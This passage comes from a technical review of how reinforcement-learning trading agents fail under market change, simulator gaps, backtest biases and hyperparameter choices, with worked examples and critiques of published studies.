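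Short windows also make validation unreliable. In the contest benchmark, the ensembles drop agents with very low Sharpe ratios over 5 days of validation and weight the rest by their ratios. A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from five daily returns has an error of about 7 in either direction, while the agents' true ratios probably differ by less than 1, so the selection is close to random. TradeMaster validates on a year of data, which reduces the error to about 1. That is still larger than most real differences between agents, and any of the 36 settings in its grid could come out on top by luck.

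Each schedule assumes something about how fast markets change. Retraining on the last 30 days makes sense if next week will look like last month, while DeepTrader's schedule makes sense if patterns from 1971 to 1999 still held in 2018. Neither team reports running the same agent on a different schedule, which would have tested these assumptions directly. Comparing their returns can't settle the question either, because DeepTrader's test ended in 2018 and the contest benchmark began in 2021.

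## How market change makes a learned policy fail

Once training stops, a policy is a fixed rule that the agent keeps applying however the market changes. Whether it then loses money depends on what has changed. The retraining schedules of FinRL and DeepTrader are based on opposite assumptions about how fast markets change.

### Three kinds of change

The probability of a single trading step is the product of four factors:

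$$P(s, a, s', r) = P(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;P(s' \mid s, a)\;P(r \mid s, a, s')$$

P(s) is how often the agent encounters state *s*, π is its policy, P(s' | s, a) is the transition rule, and the last factor gives the reward. When the market changes, π stays the same but one or more of the other three factors change.

The distribution of states, P(s), may differ between training and use. Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, trained stock-trading agents on data from 2023 and 2024, when the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for US stocks, never closed above 38.57. In April 2025 it closed above 50, more than ten standard deviations above its training average. Some of Yang's agents took the VIX as an input, and on those days they could only extrapolate. *FineFT* (2025), on futures trading, describes a similar jump in the indicators for Bitcoin in the autumn of 2022. A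 change in how often familiar states occur also matters. Training corrects a network most where the data are densest, so an agent that saw many calm days and a few crashes has only a rough policy for crashes, which does little harm until crashes become common.

The price moves that follow a given state may also change, which changes the transition probability P(s' | s, a). For example, a stock that used to keep rising after a strong month may now fall back. The agent still makes the trade that used to work, and nothing in its inputs shows that the trade is now wrong.

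Finally, the same trade in the same market may earn a different reward because a fee, a tax or the cost of borrowing shares has changed. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) has an example from a market in which participants trade electricity directly with one another. After training, a simple trial-and-error learner did about as well as bidders run by a language model. The researchers then raised the price the grid pays for surplus power from 10 to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the retail price from 20 to 27 cents. Without retraining, the learner did much worse, while the language-model bidders' results hardly changed.

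These changes often occur together. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) traces changes in how often an agent visits each state to changes in the starting states, the transitions, the reward or other parts of the interaction. In a market, for example, an agent meets more crash states because prices have begun to move differently. In the paper's tests of DQN, A2C and PPO on small grid worlds, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which part had changed, and none was best throughout. Performing well after a rise in fees is therefore not evidence that an agent will perform well after a reversal in prices.

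### A momentum trader

Suppose a price moves up or down by 1% every day and repeats the previous day's direction with probability *q*. In the training years *q* was 0.55, and the agent learned to follow yesterday's direction, going long after a rise and short after a fall. Each reversal of its position costs 0.1%. On any day it gains 1% with probability *q* and loses 1% otherwise, and it has to reverse with probability 1 − *q*. Its average daily profit is

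$$(2q - 1)\times 1\% \;-\; (1-q)\times 0.1\%$$

At *q* = 0.55 this is 0.100% − 0.045% = +0.055% a day, or about 14% a year on a constant stake. If *q* falls to 0.48, the result is −0.040% − 0.052% = −0.092% a day, a loss of about 23% a year.

The agent breaks even at *q* = 0.524. Between 0.5 and 0.524, momentum still exists, but fees exceed the gains from trading on it. Betting against yesterday's direction is profitable only when *q* is below 0.474. At 0.48, both rules lose money, and the best policy is to stay out of the market, which this agent had no reason to learn.

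Rises and falls are equally common at either value of *q*. If the state is just yesterday's direction, P(s) has not changed, and a check that compared the agent's inputs with its training data would find nothing wrong. The problem shows up only in the profit, and only slowly. Suppose the owner knows that the old gross return was exactly 0.10% a day. The new one is −0.04%, a fall of 0.14 percentage points. The average of *n* daily returns has a standard error of 1%/√*n*, so the fall amounts to two standard errors when √*n* = 2/0.14, or after about 200 trading days. By then the agent has lost roughly 19% of its stake. Even after that long, the measured fall would be smaller than two standard errors about half the time.

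A change in reward can make the same agent unprofitable even if *q* stays at 0.55. If a reversal costs 0.3% instead of 0.1%, fees take 0.135% a day and the agent loses 0.035% a day.

### Values for states absent from training

Suppose the agent's input is the size of yesterday's move, which in training was always +1% or −1%. With *q* at 0.55, a long position earns 0.1% on average after a rise and loses 0.1% after a fall. A critic that fits a straight line through these two points will estimate that a long position earns 0.5% after a 5% jump. The training data contain no moves that large, and after a real one the price might as easily drop back.

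Critics in common use are more complicated than a straight line, but they have the same weakness. Training corrects a critic's estimates only for states in the data. For other states, the estimates are whatever the network's weights happen to produce. Because the agent chooses the trade with the highest estimate, it tends to overestimate that trade's value. If three trades are all worth zero and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1%, the highest of the three estimates will average +0.85%. In a familiar state, the agent would make that trade, receive a poor reward and lower the estimate. In a state absent from the data, it receives no reward, so the error goes uncorrected. Each estimate also builds on the one for the next state, so the error can spread to the familiar states that lead there.

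Wibowo and colleagues call this a problem of data coverage, since a policy can run into situations that the data covers poorly even when the environment hasn't changed. A replay environment partly solves this problem because the agent can try trades that nobody made at the time, but only on recorded days.

A deep Q-network uses its value estimates to choose every trade, so errors in them affect its trading directly. PPO, A2C and TD3 need the critic only in training, but their actor networks also extrapolate. For an unfamiliar state, they still output a definite set of trades, with no indication that it is a guess.

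### One history, replayed many times

Write the return from holding a stock on day *t* as a predictable part, *m*, which depends on the state, plus news that no one could foresee, ε. If the agent passes through the same recording *K* times, its average experience of that day is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_t^{(k)} = m(s_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

for any *K*. In backgammon the dice fall differently in each game, so luck averages out over many games. In a replay the news of day *t* is the same in every pass. With a typical stock's 0.02% a day for *m* and 2.5% for ε, a thousand passes give the agent a very precise estimate of a number that is almost all noise.

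The training objective rewards agents for memorising this noise. In the momentum example, an agent that has memorised the direction of every training day earns 1% a day before fees and 0.955% after them, while the rule that captures the real pattern earns 0.055%. A year of trading has only about 250 directions to store, and the FinRL contest agents had more than 23,000 weights in their first layer alone. Memorising is also easy because a realistic state contains exact prices and dozens of indicators, which together let the agent identify each training day. On new days the stored directions are useless, and the agent pays fees for positions unrelated to what the market does next.

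### Shift, fitted noise and no signal

When an agent does well in training but later loses money, the market may have changed, or the agent may have learned noise. The momentum trader example shows how to tell which happened. The table gives daily profit after fees, and its middle column covers days from the training years that were held out of training.

| Cause of the later loss | Training days | Unseen days, same years | Later days |
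|---|---|---|---|
| Market change: *q* was 0.55 and is now 0.48 | +0.055% | +0.055% | −0.092% |
| Fitted noise: *q* was always 0.50, but 55% of training days happened to repeat | +0.055% | −0.050% | −0.050% |
| No signal: *q* was always 0.50, and the training data showed it | −0.050% | −0.050% | −0.050% |

The case in the middle row is quite likely. Even with no momentum, a 250-day year has about a 6% chance of showing 55% or more repeats, and an agent that can look for hundreds of patterns will find some that did as well. In the bottom row, the agent loses only because it keeps trading. Lin and colleagues found something close to this in three of the four market periods they measured, when their agents' stock picks beat the average stock by less than the trading cost.

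The later days can't separate these causes, because telling a *q* of 0.48 from one of 0.50 takes about 2,500 trading days, or ten years. Unseen days from the training years are more useful, but telling a gross return of 0.1% from zero still takes about 400 of them, and they only help if nobody has used them to choose settings.

### Experiments that change the market and keep the agent

A simulated market gives the cleanest test, because the experimenter can change one thing at a time. In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, Moret and Lillo (2026) trained a deep Q-network with several refinements to act as a market maker in a simulated order book, the exchange's list of waiting orders. A market maker continually offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and it earns the difference. Its main risk is that one-sided trading leaves it holding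 a large position while the price moves against it.

Moret and Lillo trained an agent in a simulator where each incoming order was equally likely to be a buy or a sell. They then tested it in the same simulator, changing only the order flow, which now came in regimes. Within each regime the probability of a buy was constant, between 0.2 and 0.8, and the average regime lasted between 15 and 240 orders. The longer the regimes lasted, the lower the average profit. In a sample episode, the agent repeatedly hit its limit of eight units held or owed, and its losses came at the same times. As regimes lengthened, a version with a small penalty for holding a position eventually lost money on average. With a penalty five times as large, average profit also fell, but more slowly.

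The agents were profitable on new episodes with balanced order flow and failed when the transition rule changed, so this design isolates the effect of market change. Lasting buying pressure also changed which states the agent visited, pushing it to the edge of its position limit. A standard formula from control theory also lost money once the probability of a buy was more than about 0.08 away from one half, while the learned agent stayed profitable from roughly 0.40 to 0.60. These results are for a market of random orders, with profits measured before fees.

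Real markets offer no such control, but Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, comes fairly close with options on the S&P 500. A call option is the right to buy the index at a fixed price. It usually loses value when the index falls, so its holder can offset the risk by selling some of the index short. The Black–Scholes formula gives the standard amount, called delta, and at a delta of 0.5 the holder sells short half a unit of the index per option. Zernikov trained TD3 agents to choose the amount instead, adjusting it daily over episodes of 21 trading days. The reward falls in proportion to each day's loss and ignores gains.

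For each test year from 2015 to 2023, the agent trained on data up to two years earlier, and Zernikov used the year in between to select the model. Trading costs were zero. In every year, the agent sold less of the index short, on average, than the Black–Scholes hedge required. This makes sense because volatility usually rises when the index falls, and higher volatility raises the option's value, which offsets part of its loss. The full Black–Scholes hedge is therefore a little too large.

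The table compares the agent with Black–Scholes on the same options. Downside variance counts only unfavourable outcomes over an episode. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

| Test year | Hedge ratio, difference | Reward, difference | Downside variance | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −0.036 | +1.95* | −55%* | −16% |
| 2016 | −0.035 | +1.30* | −35%* | −3% |
| 2017 | −0.009 | +0.41* | −15%* | +21% |
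| 2018 | −0.026 | +0.52 | −37% | +1% |
| 2019 | −0.027 | +1.21* | −43%* | −17% |
| 2020 | −0.052 | −0.50 | −49%* | −1% |
| 2021 | −0.033 | +1.67* | −36%* | +15% |
| 2022 | −0.045 | −1.91* | −6% | −11% |
| 2023 | −0.019 | +0.10 | −15%* | +69%* |

In 2022 the agent behaved as it had in the good years, but it earned less reward than Black–Scholes. The index fell by 19.9%, and on 54.7% of the hedging days both the index and the option lost value, the highest share in the study. On days when the index fell, rising volatility offset only 7.9% of the resulting loss. When the index and option fell together, the agent's short position recovered 92% of the option's loss, while the Black–Scholes position recovered about 101%. On those days the agent's reward was 5.47 units per episode lower than that of Black–Scholes, and on all other days it was 3.56 units higher.

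In 2023, by contrast, option prices followed the index so closely that the Black–Scholes hedge cancelled almost all the risk, while the agent's smaller hedge left it exposed to rises in the index. This raised its variance by 69%, but much of the increase came from unexpected gains, so neither reward nor downside variance worsened.

Market change explains the 2022 loss better than fitted noise does. The smaller hedge had paid off out-of-sample in most of the earlier years, and option researchers had already described the effect behind it. Two further training runs with other seeds also lost significantly in 2022. Zernikov reduced each year's policy to a short formula, such as Black–Scholes delta plus a small correction for how far the index stands above the option's strike price. The formula for 2022 also lost, though it had far too few terms to fit individual days.

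Zernikov then ran each year's agent, unchanged, on its own test year and every later year up to 2023, for 45 combinations of agent and year. Downside variance was lower than under Black–Scholes in 36 of them and never significantly higher. Ordinary variance was lower in only 10 and significantly higher in 17. Reward, which the agents had trained on, was much less stable than downside variance. A fixed policy can therefore keep one advantage for years while losing others, and a study that reports a single measure could show either outcome.

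The 2022 test provides little independent evidence. Its 759 option episodes cover at most about a dozen non-overlapping 21-day stretches of the index, all from one bad year.

### Studies that mix market change with other causes

Yang used FinRL to build PPO agents that trade using prices and news. A language model turned each day's articles and company filings into a few numbers per stock, such as sentiment and importance. Other versions of the agents used economic data, such as the VIX and Treasury yields, instead of news, or used both. All versions trained on data from 2023 and 2024 for 21 US securities, with five seeds each. Yang then tested them on the first half of 2025, when US tariffs shook the markets, and on the calmer second half.

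| Inputs besides account data | Sharpe ratio, first half of 2025 | Sharpe ratio, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.010 ± 0.618 | 0.809 ± 0.333 |
| Prices and news | −0.411 ± 0.690 | 1.001 ± 0.853 |
| Prices and economic data | −0.007 ± 0.355 | 1.099 ± 0.695 |
| All three | −0.267 ± 0.284 | 1.038 ± 0.424 |

The differences are too small to support Yang's reading that news was a valid signal that stopped helping during the shock and recovered afterwards. The design could in principle show this, because the agents stayed the same while the market changed. But news lowered the Sharpe ratio by 0.421 in the first half of the year, and variation between seeds alone gives that difference a standard error of about 0.41. The gain of 0.192 in the second half is about half a standard error. Yang acknowledges that no version significantly beat the price-only agent in the first half and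 that five seeds give little statistical power. In the second half, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.756, far above that of any agent.

The news signal may also not have been valid to begin with. Yang measures validity by the information coefficient, the rank correlation between a feature and later returns. The abstract reports a coefficient above 0.15 on held-out data, but the paper's figures for the news features are at most 0.040 and come from the training years. Only the coefficient's average divided by its standard deviation exceeds 0.15, and only for two of the four features. Yang chose the instructions for the language model by comparing six versions on data from January 2025. The chosen version's ratio was +0.104 that month and −0.044 in February, which looks like the fitted-noise row of the momentum table. The language model also dates from July 2025, so it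 may have learned what happened after the news of the training years. That would make its readings look better in those years than on later news.

Velay, Doan and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger comparison in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning approaches to Online Portfolio Management*. They tested four algorithms common at the time (DDPG, PPO, A2C and SAC), each with four kinds of market data and four rewards, for 64 combinations. They ran 100 trials per algorithm to find good hyperparameters, then trained five agents with different seeds for each combination, 320 in all. The agents learned on S&P 500 stocks from 2010 to 2020 and traded 20 stocks in a backtest covering 2021 and 2022.

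The agents did well when judged only by returns. The ten best combinations gained 23% to 28% over the two years, while a standard mean-variance portfolio, which balances expected return against risk, lost 2%. Velay and colleagues also calculated each agent's information ratio, its average return above a benchmark divided by the volatility of the difference. The ratio in the backtest was typically about 60% of its value in validation. For the ten best combinations, it averaged only 0.04 or 0.05 and fell by 0.004 to 0.007 a month during the backtest. If the decline was steady, these combinations had lost their advantage over the benchmark by the end of the second year.

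The validation data were 60-day blocks drawn at random from the training years, so comparing validation and backtest scores nearly separates market change from overfitting, and suggests that the drop after 2020 came from a changing market. However, Velay and colleagues also used the validation blocks to pick hyperparameters and the best version of each agent, so the validation scores are partly luck, and some of the drop would have happened in an unchanged market. They also chose the 20 backtest stocks by hand for moderate to high returns over the backtest period, which inflates the backtest scores and makes the drop look smaller. The quotient is also a poor measure of quality. The worst combination lost 20% but had a higher quotient, 0.68, than most of the top ten, because its information ratio was negative in both periods and dividing one negative number by another gives a positive result.

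Velay and colleagues blame overfitting. Some of their agents never changed their holdings during the backtest, which the researchers attribute to the agents remembering which stocks had won. But each training portfolio was a random draw of 20 stocks, so a fixed set of portfolio weights can't encode past winners unless particular stocks kept the same places in the list. Unchanging holdings could equally come from an agent that never learned to use its inputs. The study shows that the agents' advantage decayed, but not how much of the decay was due to the market.

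### Strategies that kept working

Some learned strategies have reportedly survived large changes in the market. In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), reinforcement-learning market makers beat a classical quoting formula for most combinations of stock and year, across the calm market of 2019 and the Covid crash year of 2020. For Tesla, the Sharpe ratio was 1.57, against 0.43 for the formula. As in Moret and Lillo's simulator, the agents were compared with an alternative strategy exposed to the same change, so an agent could outperform it and still have lost much of its own profit to the shift.

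*AlphaPortfolio* (Cong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports the strongest contrary result. Its agent takes as input 12 months of 51 characteristics for each US stock, such as past returns, profitability and changes in inventory. A Transformer processes each stock's history, and another component compares the stocks. Every month the agent buys the tenth of the stocks with the highest scores and sells short the tenth with the lowest. It was trained on data from July 1965 to 1989 and traded from 1990 to 2016, returning 17.0% a year with a volatility of 8.5% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.00. The ratio was 1.97 from 2001 to 2016, and it was nearly the same in months of high VIX (1.71) and low VIX (1.72). The newest version of *AlphaPortfolio* (Cong, Tang and Wang, 2026) again reports a ratio above two.

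A Sharpe ratio estimated from 27 years of data has an error of only about 0.2, so luck in the test years can't explain this. The strategy also has two advantages over the agents in the studies above. It learned from many more stocks, with 1.76 million monthly observations over the whole sample, and its long and short positions cancel out much of the market's overall movement.

Still, this design gives little evidence of how a fixed policy performs as the market changes, because Cong and colleagues fine-tuned the agent every year on the newest data and do not report results without the updates. The ratio reached 4.7 early in the test period and was lower afterwards, though always above 1.4. The agent's designers also knew what happened after 1990. Nobody could have run the agent then, since the Transformer dates from 2017, and academics identified many of the characteristics the agent uses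 as inputs by studying returns from the test years. Cong and colleagues raise this concern and respond with the result for 2001 to 2016, but the same objection applies to those years.

Part of the profit may also have been hard to collect. When Cong and colleagues removed companies without a credit rating, which tend to be smaller and costlier to trade, the Sharpe ratio fell to 1.04. They regard this as a lower bound because they did not retrain the agent on the remaining stocks. They also report a ratio of 2.01 after a trading cost of 0.1%, slightly higher than without costs, but a fee cannot raise the ratio if the trades are the same. Given the turnover they report, such a fee should lower the yearly return by about 1.25 percentage points and the ratio to about 1.86. That would still be far higher than the ratio of any of Yang's agents, and it comes from an agent that learned from new market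 data every year.

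## Where replayed prices differ from live trading

An agent can lose money in live trading even if the market behaves exactly as it did in the training years, because a replay environment only approximates a market. The simulator gets the transition rule and the reward partly wrong. Retraining on newer prices doesn't correct these errors, because the simulator makes them with every recording. Researchers call this difference between simulated and live trading the sim-to-real gap.

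### Prices that do not react to orders

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem* (Jiang, Xu and Liang, 2017) introduced EIIE, one of the agents in the DeepTrader and TradeMaster comparisons. It states two assumptions that many later researchers adopted: zero slippage (every order goes through at once at the last price) and zero market impact (the agent has too little money to move the market).

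Suppose an agent wants to buy 1,000 shares of a stock last priced at 100.00, and other traders are offering 200 shares at 100.00, 300 at 100.05 and 500 at 100.15. In live trading, the agent would pay an average of 100.09 per share, but the simulator charges 100.00. The purchase would also use up the cheapest offers, so the agent's next purchase would start from a higher price. The recorded prices don't reflect this increase because the agent's order wasn't in the market when they were recorded.

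Replayed prices don't respond to the agent's orders, which affects how much it learns to trade. Suppose a trade would earn 0.1% of its value, but in live trading every $10,000 in the order raises the agent's average price by 0.01%. An order of $50,000 then earns $25, the maximum, and an order of $100,000 earns nothing. In the replay environment, the $100,000 order earns $100 and a $1 million order earns $1,000, so training pushes the agent towards the largest order it can afford.

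Jiang and colleagues left the account's value out of the agent's state because they assumed it was negligible compared with the market's trading volume. But in one 51-day backtest, a version of the agent turned each bitcoin into 47. A second run like that would turn the original bitcoin into more than 2,200, and an account growing at that rate would soon stop being negligible on an exchange for minor coins. They call their assumptions of zero slippage and zero market impact the main weakness of their work.

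Papers usually defend the assumption that the agent's trades don't move prices by trading only popular assets. Jiang and colleagues chose the coins with the highest trading volume, and *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework For Financial Portfolio Management* (2024) and *Combining Transformer based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Black-Litterman Model for Portfolio Optimization* (2024) make the same argument. This is reasonable for a small account, but not for a large fund. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (2019) assumes zero impact immediately after explaining that any trade affects the asset's price.

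In *Deep Stock Trading*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020) called methods that ignore slippage impractical and used two policies. One sets the portfolio weights, and the other spreads the resulting orders over a short time window to reduce trading costs.

Researchers keep the zero-impact assumption, that trades don't change prices, because it lets them try any number of trading sequences on the same stretch of history. Jiang and colleagues write that to drop it, they would need many documented examples of real trades and the market's reactions, and collecting those means trading live.

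### Trading at the price used to decide

In the example that Sun and colleagues give of a trading environment, an agent that buys *k* shares on day *t* earns

$$r_t = k\,(p_{t+1} - p_t),$$

where both prices are closing prices. If the agent's inputs include the close of day *t*, it is buying at a price it could only know once the market had closed. Jiang and colleagues make a similar assumption, but it does less harm there, since cryptocurrencies trade around the clock and one half-hour's close is practically the next one's opening price. A stock trader who waits for the close usually has to trade the next morning, after a night of news.

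A replay that lets an agent trade at a price it has already seen can show a profit that live trading would not produce. Suppose a stock is always worth 100, buyers bid 99.95 and sellers ask 100.05, and the last trade of the day is equally likely to be at either price. An agent that buys after a low close and sells short after a high one gains 0.05% a day on average in a replay without fees, or about 12.6% a year. In live trading it would buy at 100.05 and sell at 99.95, and lose money. Major stock exchanges set the official close in an auction, which reduces this effect, but the effect remains in prices recorded during the day.

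In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026), the agent observes one closing price, trades at the next opening price, and values its position at the close after that.

### Costs that add up

An agent's yearly trading cost is roughly

$$252 \times 2 \times \text{daily turnover} \times \text{cost per trade},$$

where 252 is the number of trading days and the 2 is there because the agent sells one asset and buys another. An agent that replaces 20% of its portfolio a day at a fee of 0.1% pays 252 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 10% a year. If slippage and the gap between buying and selling prices add another 0.1% per trade, it pays 20%. A strategy that earns 15% before costs would show a gain of about 5% in a backtest that charges only the fee, and lose about 5% in the market.

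The agent would also have learned to trade too often, because the simulator charged half the real cost. At the full cost, it might have learned to skip many of those trades. Deducting the missing costs from a finished backtest therefore shows how much this agent would lose, but not how an agent trained with the right costs would trade.

When an agent trades often, even small errors in its assumed trading costs become expensive. Jiang and colleagues charged 0.25% per trade and let their agents trade every half hour. At that rate, an agent that replaced a tenth of its portfolio each time would have 29% of its money left after 51 days, even if prices stayed the same. Several older strategies in their comparison ended with less than 1% of their starting money, and Jiang and colleagues blame the high fee and frequent trading for many of the poor results.

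A flat percentage also leaves out costs that depend on the market. Buyers of most UK shares pay a 0.5% tax. Currency traders pay or receive interest on positions they hold overnight, and brokers close positions when a trader's deposit no longer covers the possible losses. Saidd's simulator includes overnight interest and forced closures, but its slippage follows a fixed rule, whereas real slippage tends to grow in a crash, when an agent may most need to sell. Saidd measured performance only on the training data, so the paper doesn't show whether the added realism helps agents do better in new conditions.

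### Normalisation with future prices

Look-ahead bias is the use in a backtest of information that nobody had at the time of the trade. It can enter through something as routine as rescaling the inputs. Neural networks learn more easily from inputs of similar size, so researchers often convert each feature *x* to a z-score,

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ is the feature's mean and σ its standard deviation. A live agent can only calculate these from days that have already passed. Sun and colleagues broke this rule when they normalised each of TradeMaster's test periods with its own statistics.

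Suppose the feature is the price itself, normalised over the whole year, and the price starts at 100. If it rises steadily to 140, its mean is 120 and its standard deviation about 11.5, so the first day's z-score is −1.7. If it falls steadily to 60, the first day's z-score is +1.7. The agent receives very different inputs even though the market looks the same on that day. If its training data were also normalised over the whole period, it may have learned that a low score tends to come before a rise, and this rule works in the backtest.

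The leak is much smaller for features such as daily returns. In a good year the average daily return might be 0.1%, compared with daily swings of 1% or 2%, so subtracting it barely changes the input. TradeMaster's results also show no sign that the agents profited from the leak, since none beat the Dow index by more than about 1.4 percentage points over the three test years.

Normalising the test period with its own statistics also hides part of the market change that a live agent would face. The VIX readings far outside Yang's training data would look much less unusual if they were rescaled with the mean and standard deviation of 2025. Such a backtest can therefore make an agent seem more robust than it is, even if the agent never exploits the leak.

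### Asset lists drawn up with hindsight

Survivorship bias makes a strategy look better than it is when the test includes only assets that are still traded, or still prominent, at the end of the period. If nine stocks gain 50% and a tenth goes bankrupt, an investor who bought equal amounts of all ten gains 35%. A researcher who chooses the stocks afterwards would leave out the bankrupt one and measure a gain of 50%.

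Jiang and colleagues guarded against this by selecting coins based on their trading volume in the 30 days before each backtest. Volumes from a later date would have leaked information about future prices, because a coin's popularity depends on its past performance. Their training data still have a milder version of the problem, because the agent learned from the earlier history of coins that had become popular by the end of the training period.

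Some of the coins Jiang and Liang used were too new to have a full price history. In an earlier version, they filled the gaps with falling made-up prices so that the agent would avoid coins that didn't exist yet. The agent learned which coins these were and kept avoiding them in the backtest, even when their prices were rising strongly. The later version fills the gaps with flat prices and gives the network no way to identify individual coins.

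TradeMaster's Dow dataset has 72,994 rows, one for each of the same 29 stocks on every trading day from 2012 to 2021. An investor following the actual index would have had to replace about ten stocks in that time. Choosing the stocks with hindsight gave no visible advantage here, since EIIE's nearly equal-weight portfolio earned less than the index over the three test years.

DeepTrader's test is longer and leaves more room for bias. Wang and colleagues say they tested on three well-known stock indices, but that doesn't establish which companies the agent could buy on a given date. General Motors and Eastman Kodak were in the Dow in 2000 and went bankrupt in 2009 and 2012. Apple joined in 2015, after its price had risen about thirtyfold since the start of 2000. If the test used a list of the 2018 members, the agent could have bought Apple from the first day but never General Motors or Kodak.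 Dropping every stock with an incomplete price record would have a similar effect, because the price records of failed companies end early.

The results are compatible with such a bias but don't prove it. The buy-and-hold return of 4.17% a year is close to the Dow's growth of about 3.8%, so that baseline was probably the index. DeepTrader, EIIE and AlphaStock work in different ways, yet all beat it by 5 to 8 percentage points, and a favourable list of stocks would have lifted all three. Prices adjusted for dividends would also have added about 2 points to their returns. Buying equal amounts of every stock on the agents' list would be a better baseline, because it would benefit from the same hindsight. The bias can also work against an agent that sells short, since a list without General Motors removes a very profitable short position.

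### Evidence from live trading

Researchers have published very little about how reinforcement-learning agents perform in live trading. Jiang and colleagues ran only backtests and propose live trading as future work. However, *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025), a systematic review of 167 articles, incorrectly reports that they found a significant decline in live trading, caused by changing markets. The review also cites a 2017 paper by Tsantekidis and others as evidence that changing markets hinder reinforcement-learning agents, but that paper is about forecasting stock prices with a neural network and involves no such agents.

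The review's statistics also don't measure whether agents do worse in live markets, though the gaps described above make this plausible. Hoque and colleagues checked their meta-analysis against a synthetic dataset of 167 studies, but they built that dataset to reproduce the patterns they had seen in the literature, so the two were bound to agree.

The 2023 FinRL contest came closer to live trading because the organisers judged the agents partly on six trading days after the submission deadline. Nobody could have tuned an agent on those prices, but six days are far too few to judge skill, and the agents' orders still had no effect on the market.

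Paper trading has the same limitation, because the tester still has to assume the prices at which simulated orders fill. It does use live prices, which largely removes look-ahead bias and hindsight in the choice of assets. Trading a small amount of real money tests fees and slippage but doesn't show what would happen to a large fund.

Some agents may make money despite the lack of published evidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a gap between academic research and real-world use, and note that firms are reluctant to share code that performs well because a strategy's advantage fades once others use it. Firms also have little reason to publicise agents that failed.

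There is more live evidence on agents that run on language models, which are not trained by reinforcement learning on trading profits. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 accounts that traded users' real money in joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days, and a second group of agents that traded cryptocurrency derivatives from June to August 2026. Of all positions, 43.2% were at least 3% in profit at some point within 24 hours, and about half of those still closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculate that a mechanical rule for closing positions would have added 0.39% per position. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), forecasting skill in language-model agents doesn't reliably carry over to investment performance.

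Professional traders are also sceptical of AI agents. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that they expect to keep their jobs for a while because AI agents might go rogue and because human relationships are valuable. Traders have an obvious interest in saying so, and neither reason depends on whether an agent's backtest is accurate.

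## How hyperparameters change what an agent learns

Two agents trained on the same prices in the same simulator can learn different policies if their hyperparameters differ. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 16 hyperparameters for DQN and 24 for PPO, excluding network size. Researchers mostly worked out the usual values on games and simulated robots, where a good action earns clearly more than a bad one. The signal in a market is much weaker, which changes the effect of each hyperparameter.

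### Learning rate

The effect of the learning rate is easiest to see in an agent that keeps a single estimate *x* of what a trade earns and corrects it after every reward *r*:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,(r - x)$$

With learning rate α, *x* is a running average of roughly the last 1/α rewards. If the rewards have standard deviation σ, random variation in them makes *x* vary around the true value with a standard deviation of σ√(α/(2 − α)).

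The momentum trader described earlier makes an average of 0.1% a day before fees, with a standard deviation of 1%. At a learning rate of α = 0.1, its estimate of that average has a standard deviation of 0.23% and the wrong sign about a third of the time. At α = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to 0.07% and the sign is wrong about 8% of the time. At α = 0.001, the estimate almost never has the wrong sign once it settles, but after a year of trading it has moved, on average, only 22% of the way from zero to 0.1%.

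These numbers don't carry over directly to a neural network with thousands of weights, but the trade-off does. A high learning rate makes the policy follow recent chance outcomes, while a low one may leave it close to its random starting point when training ends.

The best-documented test on a financial task uses simulated prices. Fathi and Hientzsch (2023), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents*, trained a DDPG agent to hedge a 30-day call option. They compared it with a method that uses no trial and error and instead adjusts its networks by calculating how each trade affects the total cost. They tried four pairs of learning rates for DDPG's actor and critic, over a thousandfold range. The pair 0.00001 and 0.0001 did best, but the differences were modest compared with the variation between runs. They had cited studies from other fields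 in which agents were very sensitive to such choices. Their simulator could also generate unlimited price paths, so an agent with a low learning rate had all the data it needed, whereas real market data is always limited.

### Batch size and rollout length

Averaging a batch of *n* independent rewards divides the random error by √*n*. For the momentum trader, a batch of 64 days leaves an error of 0.125%, more than the 0.1% it is trying to detect. A batch of 2,048 days cuts the error to 0.022% but requires eight years of trading. Replaying a shorter record to fill the batch doesn't reduce the error below what that record gives on its own.

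Rollout length, the number of steps the agent trades before each update, affects how on-policy algorithms such as A2C and PPO learn. Short rollouts rely more on the critic's predictions of future rewards, while long ones use more of the actual rewards, which are noisier. With A2C's default of 5 steps on daily prices, each update covers one trading week, so a good week for bank stocks pushes the policy towards banks. A rollout of 2,048 steps, a common default for PPO, would go through the 1,468 training days used by Lin and colleagues more than once before the first policy update.

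Agents can also collect a batch from many copies of the environment. Based on experiments outside finance, *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) recommends more copies with shorter rollouts, because long rollouts can produce highly correlated data that harm the updates. In a replay environment, this helps only if the copies start on different dates, because copies that trade on the same date all see the same price move.

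### Discount factor

The horizon of an agent with discount factor γ is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). It is 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99, or about one month and five months of trading on daily prices. A reward one horizon away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

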